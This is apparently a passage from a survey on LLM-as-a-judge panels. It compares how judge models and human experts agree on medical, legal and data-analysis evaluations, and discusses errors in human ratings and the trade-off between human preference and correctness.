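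In a study of safety judgments, a panel removed one difference but not another. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge the missing information or ask for it. Four judges from the same developers as the models then assessed the 200 replies.

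GPT-5.5 rated only 14% of its own replies overconfident, which made it look like the second-best model. The other three judges rated 30% of them overconfident. Using all four judges reduced the effect of GPT-5.5's leniency toward its own replies and put it third. The ranking stayed the same whichever judge Afrasyab left out.

The panel could not correct leniency that its members shared. On 50 of the replies, the judges approved 66% to 84%, while one independent clinician approved 52% and another 70%. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The stricter clinician rejected 8 of the 31 replies that all four judges approved. Agreement with that clinician had a kappa of 0.39 when at least three judges had to approve, 0.56 when all four had to, and 0.55 for Grok 4.3 alone. With 50 replies, these differences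 in kappa are inconclusive.

Panels can be stricter than people as well as more lenient. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel scored patient-facing assistants more strictly than clinicians did on most qualities. The panel and the clinicians were within one point of each other on 79% to 93% of ratings, and agreement was lowest on clinical safety. A developer therefore can't assume a panel needs the same correction on every medical task.

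Some panels match experts closely on a narrow question. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), three judges and two physicians decided whether a model had given in to a simulated emergency patient's request. The panel's kappa was 0.96 with one physician and 0.94 with the other, about the same as the physicians' 0.94 with each other. But the physicians labeled 5% and 11% of the 95 conversations as avoiding the issue, a label the panel's majority never used.

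A panel of three judges did about as well as its best member, Gemini, at evaluating replies to users showing signs of psychosis. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.74 between the panel's majority vote and the human consensus, and 0.75 for Gemini alone. The panel's kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across the safety criteria, so agreement depended far more on the criterion than on whether the panel or Gemini did the judging.

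Evidence from law is thinner, and most of it concerns single judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had GPT-4o mark models' answers to a Polish legal exam. GPT-4o scored every exam higher than the examining committee did and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee found. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) gave judges a detailed list of the issues in each Korean court case. Strong models then agreed well with licensed lawyers, but weaker open models did not. A panel of small models would therefore be a poor substitute for one strong judge on this task.

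Agreement also depends on what the judge assesses. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a judge model and four legal experts scored 50 generated appeal judgments. Their Spearman correlation was 0.77 for whether the verdict was consistent with the reference but only 0.45 for whether the facts were. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) offers a possible reason for such gaps. Its judges relied heavily on overlap in wording with a reference answer, while medical experts concentrated on clinically important errors. If all the judges on a panel rely on wording this way, they will all accept a wrong answer that resembles the reference.

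### Errors in human ratings

Some human ratings contain no information about the answers. A third annotator in Soumik's study chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. The order was random, so this produced 14 votes for markdown and 16 for prose, and Soumik discarded the votes. Random votes lower every judge's measured agreement with people but do little to bias an aggregator fitted to enough ratings.

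Errors that are all in the same direction are harder to deal with. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined human labels for whether a chat reply used the fact supplied with it. According to the data, 18 replies had no fact to use, yet people credited at least 16 of them with using one. Each of the language model judges rejected 12 or 13 of the 18. The judges were probably right more often than the people on these replies, but a standard agreement score would count those rejections as mistakes.

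Length may sway experts too. In Feng and colleagues' study of physicians, all four systems won more accuracy comparisons than they lost when their answer was longer, even GPT-5.5, which had the worst accuracy rating overall. Longer answers may contain more correct information, so this is not proof of bias. Experts also disagree about how much confidence is appropriate. The two independent clinicians in Afrasyab's study gave different verdicts on 26% of the replies.

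Much of a judge's apparent lead over people on disputed items can come from how researchers select those items, as He and colleagues showed with ratings of software. Judges are therefore not necessarily better than people when people disagree. Showing that a human rating is wrong requires outside evidence, such as a fact the rater missed or a checkable calculation.

If a system's stated aim is to match human preferences, human votes are the correct answer even when they reward presentation, so its judges should favor formatting as much as people do. In Soumik's small sample, people chose markdown about 57% of the time. By that estimate, a judge that chooses it 97% of the time should come down to about 57%, not to the 50% of a judge that ignores formatting.

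The same aim is harder to defend when people miss errors. In the 37 DSArena comparisons where charts and correctness favored different reports, people voted for the less correct report 22 times, and a system that matched every vote would do the same. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the more correct report 29 times, so it could match at most 23 of the 37 votes. Fitting its scores more closely to the votes would mean giving sound statistics less weight. That might be fine for predicting a leaderboard, but a model trained on those scores will learn to produce attractive reports with errors that its users don't notice.

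The votes alone don't show whether users missed the errors or saw them and cared more about the charts. A developer could find out by showing some users the judges' objections and asking them to vote again. Users who change their votes probably missed something the first time, and their second vote is a better guide to what they want. For training, Sun and colleagues suggest combining human preferences with automated checks of statistical rigor. If the developer keeps the two scores separate until the last step, it can choose how much correctness to give up for a report that people like better, rather than letting that depend on what the voters noticed.
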